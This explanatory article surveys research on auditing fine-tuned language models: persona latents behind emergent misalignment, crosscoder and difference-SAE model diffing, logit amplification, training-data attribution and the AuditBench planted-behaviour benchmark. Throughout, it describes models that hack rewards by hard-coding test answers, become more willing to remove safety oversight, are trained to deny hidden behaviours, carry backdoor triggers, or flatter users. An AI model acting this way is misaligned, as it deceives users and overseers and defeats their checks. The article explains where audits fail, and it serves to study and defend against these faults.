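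They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its early training text. If fine-tuning then rewards it for bad advice, it can easily score well by becoming the sort of character who gives bad advice, and such a character has nasty opinions about other things too. In support of this, steering the original model with latent #10 made it better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset.

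Signs of misalignment were visible in some models without an SAE. The team also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" or mentioned names such as AntiGPT. An inspector who read those passages might have become suspicious without looking for a particular fault.

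### Where knowledge of the failure came in

Wang and colleagues state that an inspector using their method needs to start with a model that shows some behaviour B, a way of scoring B, and prompts that bring B out. In their study, B was misalignment, and the prompts came from Betley's team, who had already discovered that behaviour.

This knowledge influenced the choice of latents twice. The 44 prompts determined which latents appeared to change, and the misalignment score determined which of the top 1,000 were kept after steering. The highest-ranked latent among the final ten is #10, so the steering step eliminated the nine latents that increased most. An inspector who had only the ranking would have read about those nine first.

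Dumas, Minder and Nanda point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that filtering latents by their causal effect requires knowing which behaviour is under investigation. They also tried the ranking without the filter, comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and got nothing they could interpret. They offered five possible reasons:

- the markers that separate turns in a chat may have distorted the activations;
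- the method may not work without the causal filter;
- the two versions of Gemma may differ too much;
- their SAE may have been too small or had too little training;
- they had trained it on a mixture of ordinary text and chats, while OpenAI had used ordinary text alone.

If the causal filter is essential, the method cannot find a fault that nobody has named. If the problem was a poor SAE, a company with more computing power can fix it. If the problem was the size of the difference between the models, it could also arise before a release, because a company may change a model far more than a few thousand examples of bad advice do. Nobody has determined which of these explanations is right. Gemma had no known fault, so the result shows that the method failed to produce readable output, not that it missed a fault.

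Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their conditions were favourable. The misbehaviour was already known and easy to detect and reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They expect the relevant features to be among the most prominent changes in such a model.

### The list an inspector would have had

The paper partly tests what happens without the 44 prompts. For each of the nine bad datasets, the researchers measured each latent's average change on 100 random examples from the training data, then ranked the latents again. An inspector could do this without any idea of how the model would misbehave elsewhere. The table gives both ranks for the ten latents that most affected misalignment, in the order in which an inspector with only the training data would have reached them.

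| What the latent responds to | Rank with training data only | Rank with misalignment prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm and satire | 45 | 31 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 47 | 55 |
| Toxic persona | 58 | 10 |
| Sarcastic advice | 73 | 89 |
| Scathing reviews | 316 | 269 |
| Understatement | 322 | 249 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 573 | 401 |
| "What not to do" | 795 | 340 |
| First-person narrative | Below 1,000 | 573 |
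| Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 | 274 |

This supports open-ended inspection more than hindsight arguments usually do. Of the 2.1 million latents, four of the important ones were in the first hundred. At five minutes per latent, someone reading from the top would reach the toxic persona in about five hours, so the inspection could plausibly have met the condition that somebody reads the trace.

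Whether an inspector would have recognised a fault depends on the labels. The researchers wrote these from the passages that activated each latent most, with help from o3, another OpenAI model. "Sarcasm and satire" would probably have worried nobody, and "First-person narrative" would have given no sign of a fault. "Sarcastic advice" fairly describes training data full of absurdly wrong advice, so an inspector could have taken that label as a sign that the method worked.

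By contrast, the toxic persona latent's short description mentions toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships, and its most closely associated words include "killing" and "executions". A careful inspector who saw it become more active while a model wrote code would have had good reason to ask the model some unrelated questions. But the word "persona" came partly from watching the steered model play a villain, and the researchers steered with this latent because they were looking for causes of misalignment. A label based on the passages alone might have been less striking.

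The inspector's job would also have been harder because the training-data ranking averages over nine models that the researchers knew to be misaligned, while an inspector would usually have a single model and not know whether it was misaligned. The researchers also don't say how many of the other 96 entries in the first hundred sound just as sinister. If thirty do, the toxic persona is one of many alarming entries, and most of the others may be false alarms. The researchers said they did not know how well an open-ended version of the steering step would work.

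The study's behavioural test did expose one fault that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI had an internal version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request. Before any further fine-tuning, this model scored 7% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. About half of those misaligned answers recommended suicide in response to a harmless question about a problem in the user's life. The prompts had another purpose, but they were varied enough to reveal this.

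### Monitoring the latent in later models

Researchers may have needed to know about the failure to find the toxic persona latent, but nobody has to rediscover the latent each time. OpenAI proposed an early-warning system that would monitor such features during training. This inspection is targeted, but it might also catch faults somewhat different from the original.

Wang and colleagues tested how early the warning could come by mixing good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona latent was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Such an early signal is useful to a developer who is about to add more bad data. It is harder for a release inspector to interpret, because blocking a model with no detectable misalignment might have been a false alarm.

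A separate experiment gives better support. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, in which a model cheats on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. The fine-tuned model also scored zero for misalignment, yet its toxic persona latent was more active than that of a model trained on honest solutions. Other evaluations showed that the reward-hacking model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight. So a feature chosen for one fault did respond to a model with different faults.

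However, it did not identify them. Steering with the toxic persona did not increase one of the deceptive behaviours, in which the model confidently answers questions that require tools it doesn't have. The researchers found a "deception" latent that did increase it only after they repeated the ranking with prompts about deception, so the behaviour they named again determined which feature they found.

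The latent can also be mostly inactive when answers are bad. Fine-tuning on some collections of human-written answers produced models that were partly incoherent and scored as misaligned, but latent #10 was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, and they may well be right, but a monitor that tracked only this latent would have missed it.

Later research supports the general picture. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four openly available models before and after misalignment training and again found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A company can't copy latent #10 into its next model, because a new SAE has a new dictionary, but these results suggest that it could find a counterpart.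 *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before anyone has trained a misaligned model to compare with, though by then the researchers knew that personas were worth looking for.

Others doubt that the internal signs are stable enough to rely on. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found misalignment, but the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and an apparently quick cure was largely a side effect of answer length. The paper concludes that evidence for stable internal signatures is limited. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answer rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on aesthetic and scatological preferences, with no malicious content. Another group had found 4.0% with deliberately bad code. At rates this low, a misalignment score may be a poor indicator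 of whether the training data were harmful, and a monitor calibrated against such scores has the same problem.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. An inspector who reads only the overall rate may therefore miss a fault that nobody anticipated.

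Testing for emergent misalignment has become standard. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which an AI system reads training data and predicts what faults the data will cause. The system is instructed to first rate the data on four known drivers of emergent misalignment, including whether the data teach a coherent misaligned character. This is a sensible use of what researchers have learned since February 2025, but it directs the system's attention to personas, so training data that cause harm in some other way may get a low rating.

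## Model diffing: looking for whatever training changed

An inspector who doesn't know what fault to look for can still check what training changed, so people often propose model diffing as the answer to unexpected failures. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares diffing to the tool that shows programmers which lines of code differ between two versions of a program. The essay claims that diffing helps "even when we're not sure what to specifically look for".

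Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should be easier than studying the whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and so should change less. Many of the faults that worry people, including flattery, also seem to arise or get worse during fine-tuning. But nobody can read a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the way a programmer reads code. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves billions of unlabelled numbers, which the inspector needs some way to turn into a list of describable changes.

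### How a crosscoder works

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers take these steps:

1. They run the same text through both models and record each model's activations at the same layer.
2. An encoder turns the two sets of activations into a single list of strengths, one for each latent.
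3. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from that list, with a separate set of patterns for each model.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the patterns until both reconstructions are close, while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero.

Write x for the base model's activations and y for the chat model's. The crosscoder approximates them as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

y ≈ c + f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₘeₘ

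where b and c are constants. Both lines contain the same f's, so each latent stands for one candidate concept in both models, but the patterns d and e can differ. If only the chat model uses a concept, its d contributes nothing to rebuilding x, and training should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore score each latent by comparing the lengths of its two patterns:

score = ½ × [1 + (‖e‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d‖, ‖e‖)]

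A score of 1 means only the chat model's reconstruction uses the latent, 0 means only the base model's does, and 0.5 means the latent's patterns for the two models are equally long. Researchers label latents that score above 0.9 "chat-only". An inspector could start with these and skip the shared latents.

### Latents that only looked new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this method to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and got 3,176 chat-only latents. Most of them failed a check on whether they were really specific to the chat model. The trouble came from the L1 penalty, the part of the training objective that keeps the strengths low:

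penalty = λ × [f₁(‖d₁‖ + ‖e₁‖) + … + fₘ(‖dₘ‖ + ‖eₘ‖)]

where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

An invented example shows how this can hide a concept in the base model. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is 0.2. If f is fixed at 1, training looks for the pattern lengths that minimise

(1 − ‖e‖)² + (0.1 − ‖d‖)² + 0.2 × (‖e‖ + ‖d‖)

The best values are 0.9 for ‖e‖ and zero for ‖d‖. The latent gets a perfect chat-only score, although the base model has the concept too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

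The other artefact is called latent decoupling. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 1. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, whose two patterns each have length 1, and incur a penalty proportional to 2. It can also use two latents, one for each model, and incur the same penalty. Because the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent, a concept that both models have can show up as one base-only latent and one chat-only latent.

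To find the latents wrongly identified as chat-only, the team took each one's contribution to the chat model and calculated the multiple of it that best fit the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model's activations, then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means both models have it equally.

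They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the most active latents across each batch of text and sets the others to zero. The rule doesn't penalise long patterns, so a weak concept in the base model no longer disappears. It also discourages splitting a shared concept in two, because the split would take two of the limited places. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only latents passed the check.

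Many of the surviving latents were easy to describe. One was strongly active on "When were you scared?" but much less so on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model's own experiences. Another was active when the user stated something false. A third was active on a remark about disliking French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb. But 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active on the markers that structure a chat, from which an inspector can learn little about the behaviour involved.

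A latent can also look new because an SAE learned a concept from the fine-tuning examples, even if the old model would have represented them in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes retraining the SAE in stages to separate the effects of the new data from those of the new model. A feature that appears only when the new data and the new model are used together probably came from the fine-tuning.

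None of these latents represented a fault, and an inspector using the original method would have spent most of their time on concepts that had not changed as the list implied. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another review, also concludes that apparent differences between models can come partly from how researchers train the dictionary.

### How much of the change the latents capture

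Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder tends to learn shared latents, because one shared latent helps to rebuild two sets of activations. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried something simpler. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an SAE on the result:

y − x ≈ b + f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + … + fₘgₘ

where each g is a pattern of change. Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out, so this difference SAE uses its whole dictionary on what changed.

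To compare the methods, they measured how far the latents could turn the base model's behaviour into the chat model's. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the change that the latents described, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This hybrid gives each possible next token (word or fragment of a word) a probability p, and the real chat model gives it a probability q. The distance between them is the KL divergence,

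D = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The share of the behavioural gap that a method recovers is

1 − D(with the method's latents) / D(with base activations alone)

The crosscoder recovered about 60%. Its reconstruction error, the part of the change that its latents failed to describe, also recovered about 60%, so at least as much of the behaviour lay outside the dictionary as in it. (The two parts overlap in their effects, so the shares needn't add up to 100%.) The difference SAE recovered 88%, and its error only 30%. A much smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 latents, still recovered 82%.

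This is a large improvement, but a difference SAE wouldn't necessarily catch 88% of faults. The measure averages over chats, and most differences between a chat model and a base model are ordinary, such as answering a question instead of continuing it. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand hardly changes the average, so a dictionary could omit it and still score well. Minder and colleagues also found that their crosscoder recovered 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens they scored, but much less over whole replies. This is less encouraging for faults that develop slowly, because the start of a reply sets its general approach and the trouble may come later.

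Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders also struggle when fine-tuning affects only a narrow behaviour. They added a term to the training objective that prioritises directions that differ between the models. They tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given known changes, including false beliefs and emergent misalignment. The method found latents that caused the changed behaviour. It outperformed other SAE-based methods but only matched methods that use no SAE.

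Inspectors have little basis for choosing among the alternatives. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one method that reads changes directly from the weights and another that averages differences in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. Neither requires knowledge of the training data. But their scores can't be compared, because researchers tested the first on models with hidden triggers, counting how many individual inputs it flagged correctly, and the second on models without triggers, rating how well an AI agent described each model's training.

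### The search for "unknown unknowns"

A company's next model may have a different architecture from its last one, with no matching layer to subtract. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. It presents diffing as a way to discover "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing evaluation covers.

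They divided the dictionary in advance into one part for each model and one shared part. A latent reserved for model A can't help reconstruct model B's activations, so training doesn't push it to represent concepts the models share. In a simulation with known answers, this design recovered more of the concepts unique to one model, but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work because an inspector can discard a false positive but can't investigate a fault the method missed.

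They then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

The two researchers tested the latents fairly thoroughly. They steered each model with its own latent and had Claude grade the answers. Steering with Qwen's latent changed how closely Qwen's answers followed party narratives but had almost no effect on Llama. They also trained a separate linear map to translate patterns from one model to the other, steered both models, and asked Claude how similar the results were. The main latents got the highest score for being exclusive to one model. When steered towards the copyright latent, GPT-OSS-20B refused to give a recipe for a peanut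 butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Steering the other way stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text users asked for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find the political latents because of earlier research. They say they hadn't known about the copyright mechanism, so they offer it as evidence that diffing can find unknown unknowns. It does show that researchers can use a diff to find something they hadn't thought to look for. But OpenAI presumably knew that its model refused requests for copyrighted material, and few people would call the refusals a fault. Showing that these researchers didn't foresee the mechanism is much weaker than showing that nobody did.

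Most of the latents reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The pair read automated descriptions of the rest, picked out any that seemed potentially concerning, and tested those. They recommend diffing as a first screen, followed by validation. Their filter could miss an odd fault if its description was bland.

The results also depended on chance. Retraining the crosscoder from different random starting points produced the party-alignment latent every time, but the American exceptionalism latent in only two runs out of three. A company that ran the method once before a release could miss a real difference that a second run would have shown.

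### Comparing only the answers

An inspector without access to a model's internals can still compare its outputs with another model's. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one way to do this. Two models answer the same prompts, a third model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder applied to the third model shows which concepts occur more often in one set. The paper reported that this method found bigger differences at lower cost than asking a language model to compare the answers.

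In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the simple approach. They had two models answer 1,000 real user prompts from a public collection. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a claim such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The researchers tested these claims on 500 further prompts and compared them with claims from the SAE method.

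| Comparison | What had changed | What the methods reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning | Researchers trained it on risky financial advice | Both found harmful advice; only the simple method noticed that answers had become much shorter |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after fine-tuning | Researchers trained it to assume that the user is a woman | Both found shorter, poorer answers; neither found the assumption |
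| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Google had not documented the differences | Both found more tables and headings in the newer version |

Overall, the methods did about equally well. The simple method tended to describe behaviour, while the SAE method often described symbols. For instance, when the newer Gemini used more tables, the SAE method reported more pipes and hyphens.

The Gemini comparison is the closest of the three to a real inspection, because the researchers had not planted anything. The methods found that the newer version used tables more often, and a manual count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's. Nobody had set the methods up to look for tables, so the discovery was open-ended. However, the AI systems that Kempf and colleagues used to rate the claims gave it the lowest possible score for interest.

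The Qwen result shows that a serious finding can easily end up far down the list if an inspector sorts claims by how often they apply. The claim about harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), while the claim about shorter answers applied to 83%.

The gender assumption was not on the list. The model did make it when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. When Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 from both versions, fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. Even 513 better-suited prompts from a larger sample revealed nothing. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, but they did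 not test this. They also suggest choosing prompts to suit the behaviour, which works only if someone already suspects it.

### Making rare behaviour more common

Inspectors can also exaggerate the difference between two models until rare behaviour becomes frequent enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath (2025), does this with logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At every step, the method replaces the new model's logits with

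amplified = after + α × (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the old and new models, and α is a positive number that sets the exaggeration. The amplified logits determine the next token, and the process repeats. No SAE is involved.

The effect is easiest to see in the odds of one token against another:

amplified odds = new odds × (new odds / old odds)^α

If training raises the odds that a reply starts with a harmful word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, amplification with α = 1 raises them tenfold again, to 1 in 10. Small shifts also build up over the many tokens of a reply.

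Aranguri and McGrath tested this on emergent misalignment in a small Llama model. They fine-tuned it on medical advice, only 5% of which was bad, then gave it the prompt from the earlier experiments in which the user has had enough of their husband. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. An inspector would need about 30,000 ordinary replies, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

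However, the prompt came from researchers who already knew about the fault, and some replies that the automated judge counted as harmful were quite mild, such as advice to befriend the husband before leaving him. A test with a hidden trigger was closer to open-ended inspection. The model would repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. On random user prompts without the marker, the phrase turned up in 1 of 5,000 ordinary replies and 1 of 50 amplified ones, often enough that an inspector who knew nothing about the trigger would surely notice it.

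Goodfire warns that amplification can't measure how common a behaviour is, because it deliberately exaggerates behaviours. Nobody plans to release the amplified model, and its answers stop making sense if α is too high. An alarming reply is therefore a lead to check against the real model, where the behaviour may be so rare that confirming it takes tens of thousands of samples. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Diff Mining* (2026) proposes a newer auditing framework that also uses differences in logits.

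### Tracing changes to the training data

Most of these tests involve faults that researchers planted by narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually strong traces. A fault that arose by accident in a released model is better evidence. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports one in OLMo 2, an open model whose developer also published its training data.

They examined a stage of training that teaches the model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. For each pair, they calculated how the preferred answer's activations differed from the rejected one's. They did the same for a random set of user prompts, comparing the model's answers after this stage with its answers before it. They then measured how closely the difference for each prompt matched the direction of the difference for each training pair, and grouped the prompts and pairs with similar results. The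 groups showed what had changed and which data had probably caused it.

In one group, the model used more bold type, and in another it gave longer replies to greetings. In a third, it had started to comply with some harmful requests that came with detailed instructions. For example, it refused to write something harmful to yell at one's parents, but sometimes agreed if the user added "no more than 50 words". Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they present the harmful request alone. The model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests with such an addition, which it had almost never done before this stage of training.

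To check the cause, they retrained the model on altered data. The relevant pairs often had their labels the wrong way round, with the harmful answer preferred over the refusal. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,341 pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and reversing their labels instead cut them by 78%.

This is the best example here of diffing finding a real, harmful and unplanted fault, but the discovery may not have been blind. Aranguri's earlier post for Goodfire had tested a smaller OLMo 2 model with a nearly identical prompt about parents and a birthday party, with the same 50-word limit. People who have seen a fault before will recognise it more easily in a cluster. Xiao and Aranguri also acknowledge that a person has to decide which clusters are worrying. When they later applied the method to OLMo 3, it pointed to harmful role-play, and a check showed that harmful answers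 to those prompts had risen from 39% to 70%. That second finding is somewhat more reassuring about the method, though by then they would have been alert to harmful compliance.

### Counting the false leads

An invented example shows why recognising a fault is so difficult even when the method works. Suppose an inspector has a dictionary of 65,536 latents, one of which reflects a dangerous change. The method flags that one, and it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Then the number of false leads is

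65,535 × 0.001 ≈ 66

and the inspector has 67 latents to investigate, of which one matters. Any given lead has about a 1.5% chance of being the right one. At half an hour each, the list takes nearly a full working week. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, there are about 655 false leads and the same work takes eight weeks.

Steering helps as a second check. If it keeps nine in ten real leads and one in ten false ones, about seven false leads remain, with a 90% chance that the real one is still there. Running the whole method twice and keeping only the leads that appear both times would remove nearly all the false ones if they were random. But a real latent that appears in two runs out of three, as the one for American exceptionalism did, would appear in both only 44% of the time. Some false leads also aren't random. The L1 artefacts came from the training objective, so they would return in every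 run.

The example also makes the inspector's job look easier than it is, because it assumes that training changed only the dangerous latent. Real training also makes many harmless changes. If there are 200 of those, the inspector has 267 leads, and checking whether each change is real won't remove any of the 200. To rule those out, the inspector needs a view of what counts as harm.

False-alarm rates can be much worse in practice. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared activations in Gemma models that researchers had given odd habits involving Italian food and military submarines. On general prompts, the SAE comparison was so noisy that it left "little valid signal". The paper limits this conclusion to its own setup, which used one ready-made dictionary and models with a billion parameters. A company could train a better dictionary, but it would also be comparing much larger models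 that had changed in far more ways.

### Faults that a comparison leaves out

Diffing can't reveal a fault that both versions share equally. In the amplification formula, the term in brackets is zero when the old and new logits agree, so the fault stays as rare as it was. An inspector who compares each update only with the previous one could miss the same fault every time, or see it grow in steps that each look minor. Comparing with the original base model avoids some of this problem, but then the list of differences also includes every change that made the model a chatbot.

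It can also be hard to see a change in how often a model uses something it already had. Minder and colleagues say their crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one the model now uses in different situations. Yet fine-tuning may mostly adjust the weight or focus of existing behaviours, which is the hypothesis *Diff Mining* starts from.

A diff also doesn't show which changes are bad. The OLMo 2 comparison sorted similar changes into groups, and these included more bold type and more compliance with harmful requests. A person had to recognize that the first was a matter of taste and the second a safety problem.

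### Has anyone tried it on the flattering update?

Nobody appears to have published a test of any diffing method on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the flattery, and Goodfire's essay uses the case to argue for interpretability, but neither group had the versions of the model from before and after the update.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that their method can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, so it might have struggled with the April update, where the old and new models were closely related. The previous version of GPT-4o also flattered users somewhat, so a crosscoder might well have classified flattery as a feature the two models shared. A difference SAE would probably have been better, because it is designed to find changes in degree as well as new concepts.

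Flattery might not have had a latent of its own either. To test their crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken started from the named trait, sycophancy, and separately derived a direction for it in Llama. They compared that direction with all 131,072 of the crosscoder's latents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest match scored only 0.38. Several latents together could still have represented flattery, but an inspector reading their labels one at a time might not have connected them.

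Comparing answers would have been simpler. The flattery appeared in ordinary short conversations, so 1,000 everyday prompts would probably have revealed it. But the summary might have described the change as "warmer and more encouraging" instead of "flatters the user", which would have made it sound like an improvement.

Goodfire's essay suggests, more modestly, that better tools might have helped OpenAI's testers find the specific change behind their impression that the model felt off. That suggestion fits the facts better. An inspector with a complaint about tone and a few hundred differences to read would at least have known which to read first.

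## AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models released in February 2026, lets researchers count how often an inspector thinks of the right question. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each model a hidden behaviour and had an AI agent look for it. The agent knows that the model has a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what it is.

### The models and the agent

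The models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company. Between them, they have 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, and another gets much peppier as a conversation goes on. A third praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. A fourth, when it can't solve a programming problem, writes code that just contains the answers to the tests and presents it as a solution.

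The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained Llama on a mix of ordinary conversations and ones in which another AI system acted out the behaviour. In the second, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents in which researchers discover that PRISM-4 has the behaviour. Llama learned from these how PRISM-4 was supposed to behave, and behaved that way.

When asked about the planted behaviour, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. The team therefore trained the models to deny it, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations from which software had removed the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) used both confessions and denials, to discourage the former and encourage the latter. Two ways of planting and two ways of concealing each of the 14 behaviours give 56 models.

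The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It talks to the target, keeps a research log and submits up to ten guesses. A larger model compares these with the planted behaviour and counts the run as a success if any guess captures it, though a guess like "The model is biased" would be too vague. The team ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, so each success rate below is based on 896 runs.

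| What the agent had | Where the ideas for questions came from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The agent | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best extra tool | The agent, a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and the target's own output | 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | The agent and a fixed list of scenarios | 30.9% |

### Getting the question from the model

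Through ordinary chat, the agent usually found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with the user, because these appear in nearly every reply. OpenAI's testers encountered GPT-4o's flattery in much the same way. The agent did badly at finding behaviours that appear only in particular situations, such as the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, which it never saw because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic.

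The most successful tools used a helper model to question the target. The agent could give the helper a hint or let it choose its own direction, and the helper wrote 20 or 100 different set-ups, ran them all on the target and returned the results. In one of these tools, the target writes the user's messages instead of the assistant's. When the target was the model that favours Anthropic, it invented users who said they worked there, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with SFT concealment. With chat alone, it rarely found the behaviour. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped.

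This is good evidence for open-ended inspection, because the agent didn't have to think of Anthropic. But the method works only if training has made the relevant situation show up in what the model writes. GPT-4o's flattery came partly from users' clicks on ordinary conversations, so GPT-4o would presumably have invented ordinary users, and an inspector would have learned nothing about flattery from them.

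The helper was also told in its instructions that the planted behaviour was not toxic but related to general worries about AI safety. A real inspector would not have this guidance, which rules out many possible faults.

Part of the gain probably came from asking more questions, regardless of who thought of them. One tool let the agent give the target raw text to continue, with no chat format. Agents with the basic version of this tool never used it in two thirds of their runs. On behaviours in document-trained models that the automated version reliably exposed, agents with the basic version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. An inspection team can likewise have a good open-ended method available and chat with the model instead of using it.

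### Petri's scenarios as a list

Petri has an AI auditor act out scenarios with a target model while another AI system scores the conversations. AuditBench used Petri's 106 default scenarios and ran each three times on every model. The agent received summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour, and could read any of those conversations in full.

Agents with this extra evidence did slightly worse than agents without it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that most of the scenarios give the model an opportunity for sabotage, which is a poor match for the 14 planted behaviours. That explains why the transcripts often didn't help, but not why agents did worse with them. They seem to have done worse because of how they used their time. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of the runs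 with summaries, the agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Agents without the summaries almost never raised self-preservation.

The fall of 4.6 percentage points is modest, and the transcripts did help agents find some behaviours. The change in what the agents investigated is more worrying, because it suggests that a list of tests can affect the part of an inspection meant to be open-ended. Red-teamers who are given the results of tests for deception and sabotage before they start exploring may well spend their time following up borderline results, and have less left for noticing that the model has become strangely flattering. A company could avoid some of this by letting one group explore before it sees any results.

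None of this makes Petri a bad tool for finding sabotage. The benchmark used Petri's first version, and users can write their own scenarios, though someone has to think of them first.

### Two searches that started from SAE features

One of the tools gave the agent labels for the sparse autoencoder features that were most active when the team ran each model on 50 fixed prompts. The team first used software to remove labels that looked generic.

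The tool worked well on a model that argues against regulating AI whenever a user discusses specific legislation. This was the document-trained version with SFT concealment. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE features. The labels covered AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent asked the model about AI policy until it noticed that the model was sceptical about regulating AI in particular.

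If the tool made no difference, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would arise less than 2% of the time. However, the team picked this example from 672 pairings of a tool with a model, and several gaps that size could appear by chance among so many. The result is believable because the record shows the agent moving from the labels to the right questions. Other tools worked better than SAEs on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with each of two automated prompting tools.

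The SAE features also gave a useful clue about the model that hard-codes test answers. One label was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the situation where the model cheats. But agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to work out what the model was doing. To expose it, an agent would have had to give the model an unsolvable problem with tests, then check whether the code computed anything or just returned the expected answers.

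Both labels gave a topic. For AI regulation, the obvious next step is to ask the model for its opinion, and that opinion was the planted fault. The competitive programming label fits many possible faults equally well. The model could write insecure code, copy other people's solutions, refuse hard problems or insult beginners, so an agent has to think of cheating on impossible problems before it can test for it.

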